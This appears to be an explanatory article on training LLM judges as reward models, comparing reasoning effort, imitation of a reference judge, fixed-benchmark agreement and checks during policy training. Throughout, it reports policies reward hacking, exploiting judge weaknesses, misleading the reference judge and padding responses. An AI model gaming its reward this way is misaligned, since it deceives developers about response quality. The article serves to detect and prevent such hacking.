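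This is the best evidence in favor of longer reasoning in a judge. The policies trained against the low-effort judge also reached high training scores sooner, which suggests that this judge was easier to exploit. Going from 43 tokens to 200 added 6.1 points of agreement, and going from 200 to 982 added only 3.4. The policies still did better with the high-effort judge, although a developer looking only at agreement might have stopped at medium effort.

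Reasoning gave pairwise judges the same advantage, with an accuracy of 94.8% against 90.0% without it. Training a policy against them took about six times as long.

### Was it the length of the reasoning?

The long traces also imitated the reference judge's most careful reasoning, so length and imitation increased together. The reference judge supplied both the labels and the final scores.

The judges' training sets also differed. For the low- and medium-effort judges, Liu and colleagues kept only items on which the shorter reasoning gave the same score as high-effort reasoning. This left the low-effort judge with about 125,000 examples, compared with 164,000 for the high-effort judge. The filtering probably also removed many of the items that need careful reasoning.

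Comparing judges with similar agreement helps to separate these explanations:

| Judge | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated high-effort traces | 89.34 | High reference scores |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated medium-effort traces | 85.99 | In between |
| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
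| 4B, imitated high-effort traces | 85.94 | High reference scores |

The two judges at 85.99 both reasoned before scoring, but the one that had never seen the reference judge's traces gave no lasting benefit. An untrained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning on produced only limited improvement. Reasoning before the verdict therefore wasn't enough, and the judges that helped most had learned to reason like the model that would later grade the policies.

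It is also doubtful that the policies really improved. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the best-scoring policies got their scores by misleading the reference judge as well.

This changes what the effort results mean. A small judge that imitates long traces may copy the reference judge more closely, including its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy also scores well with the original. Policies trained against the other judges exploited weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share, so their reference scores fell. Both cases are reward hacking, but only the second was visible in the reference scores. The experiment shows that imitating long reasoning helps a small judge keep agreeing with the reference judge as the policy changes, but not that users would get better responses.

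*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges trained with GRPO to reason with judges trained by imitation to give only an answer. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests, but the answer-only judges were generally better at training policies. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which peaked at a rating of 1048 with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 1013 with the answer-only one.

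That comparison also changes both the training method and the response mode, so it can't show that reasoning caused the harm. Its result fits the poor performance of Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges but conflicts with their finding that answer-only judges were worse. The choice of reference judge, data and policies may explain the difference.

A cleaner test would be to train judges on the same labels with equally long traces from two teachers, use each judge to train a policy, and have people compare the policies. Length would be the better explanation if both judges worked equally well, and imitation would be the better one if only the traces from the reference judge helped.

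### Why accuracy on a fixed benchmark isn't enough

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table above, but policies still exploited it. Plesner and colleagues found a similar mismatch with 12 judges on medical questions. Six of them are shown below, with F1 agreement and policy scores averaged over three frontier reference models. The policy, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.33 before training.

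| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Policy score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Agreement did help identify the weakest judge, LFM2, which also seriously damaged smaller policies. But it couldn't distinguish Gemma 4 26B from Qwen3-8B, which had the same F1 and very different results. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.46 may be due to chance. The cause of Qwen3-8B's failure as a judge is unknown, but it is unlikely to be chance, because policies of all three sizes ended below their starting scores.

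All 12 judges ran at low reasoning effort, and several still improved the policy considerably. A written rubric may partly replace a long reasoning trace, though Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judge failed even with a rubric.

One reason for the mismatch is that a benchmark uses fixed responses, while a policy's responses change during training. Suppose judge A makes random mistakes on 10% of responses. Judge B is always wrong about one kind of padded response, which makes up 5% of the benchmark, and right about everything else. B's benchmark accuracy is higher, at 95% against 90%. But if B overrates those padded responses, training will make them more common. Once they make up 80% of the policy's responses, B's accuracy is 20%, while A's is still 90%.

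The kind of mistake a judge makes can matter more than how many it makes. Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm. Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on coding problems in which random errors in up to 20% of rewards lowered results by about one point.

Agreement also doesn't directly measure how a judge's scores compare within a group, which is what GRPO uses. A judge could score every response in a group two points too high and still rank them perfectly, or be close on every score and rank them backwards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* therefore counts how many pairs of responses within a group a judge can tell apart. This count is useful, but it doesn't show whether the judge puts the responses in the right order, so the developer should also have people rank some groups of the policy's own responses to check.

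A short trial run with two or three candidate judges is more informative than another benchmark, but it can still mislead. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the fastest changes came only after 700 steps or more.

### Whether the judge should see the policy's reasoning

If the policy reasons before it answers, the developer has to choose how much of that reasoning the judge reads. Liu and colleagues' policies answered without reasoning first, so their results don't help with this choice.

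The main reason to hide the reasoning from the judge is that it can sway the scores, as the previous section showed. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) evaluates seven models that can reason continuously during a spoken conversation. A judge scored all seven higher in this mode, by up to 8.4%. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only what a user would hear, six of the seven models lost most of that gain.

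Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge also has drawbacks. The judge can't detect when a correct answer rests on bad reasoning, and its score doesn't limit how long the policy reasons, so Raj and colleagues needed a separate length penalty.

For a chatbot whose users see only the final response, the sensible default is to hide the reasoning from the judge and limit its length separately. For a tutor that has to show its working, the steps are part of the product, so the judge should grade them. A developer can also keep the reasoning out of the reward and have another model inspect a sample of it. Because the inspections don't affect the reward, training doesn't reward the policy for making its reasoning look good to the inspecting model.

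### What to check while the policy trains

The training judge's score is the least useful measure, because the policy is learning to raise it whether or not its responses improve. A second judge should come from a different developer and not have supplied labels or traces. The advantage initially reported in *Never Stop Thinking* came from a judge that had also generated training data and provided rewards. With a different judge, it became a disadvantage for all seven models, and the two judges' rankings of the models were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

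If the training score rises while the second judge's score falls, the developer should stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint. If both rise, the policy may still be exploiting a weakness that the judges share. The Llama policy from Liu and colleagues' experiment scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, which put it above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark's judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the policy's training.

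Adding more judges helps only a little. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use tasks and found that the best ones tended to fail on the same hard items, so a majority vote of three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. But on 99% of items, at least one judge in the pool was right. Disagreements between judges are therefore a good place to look for errors, at least when the responses don't come from a policy optimized against those judges.

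People should read those cases along with a random sample, since judges that share a weakness will agree with each other. A small sample is enough to catch a common problem. If 30% of responses have the same fault, ten random responses will include at least one of them 97% of the time. Measuring a modest improvement takes a larger sample, because 100 blind comparisons with the starting model give a win rate only to within about ten points.

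Response length is the easiest thing to track. The developer should plot it separately for different kinds of prompts, including some that need only a few words, because an overall average could have hidden the extra sentences in Raj and colleagues' short answers. The same plot should include the share of responses that hit the cap.

When the policy's responses get longer, the developer can compare old and new responses of similar length to see whether the policy has improved in other ways, as Singhal and colleagues did. If people see no improvement at equal length and don't find the extra text useful, the developer should correct the judge's length preference or limit the length of the policy's responses before training continues.
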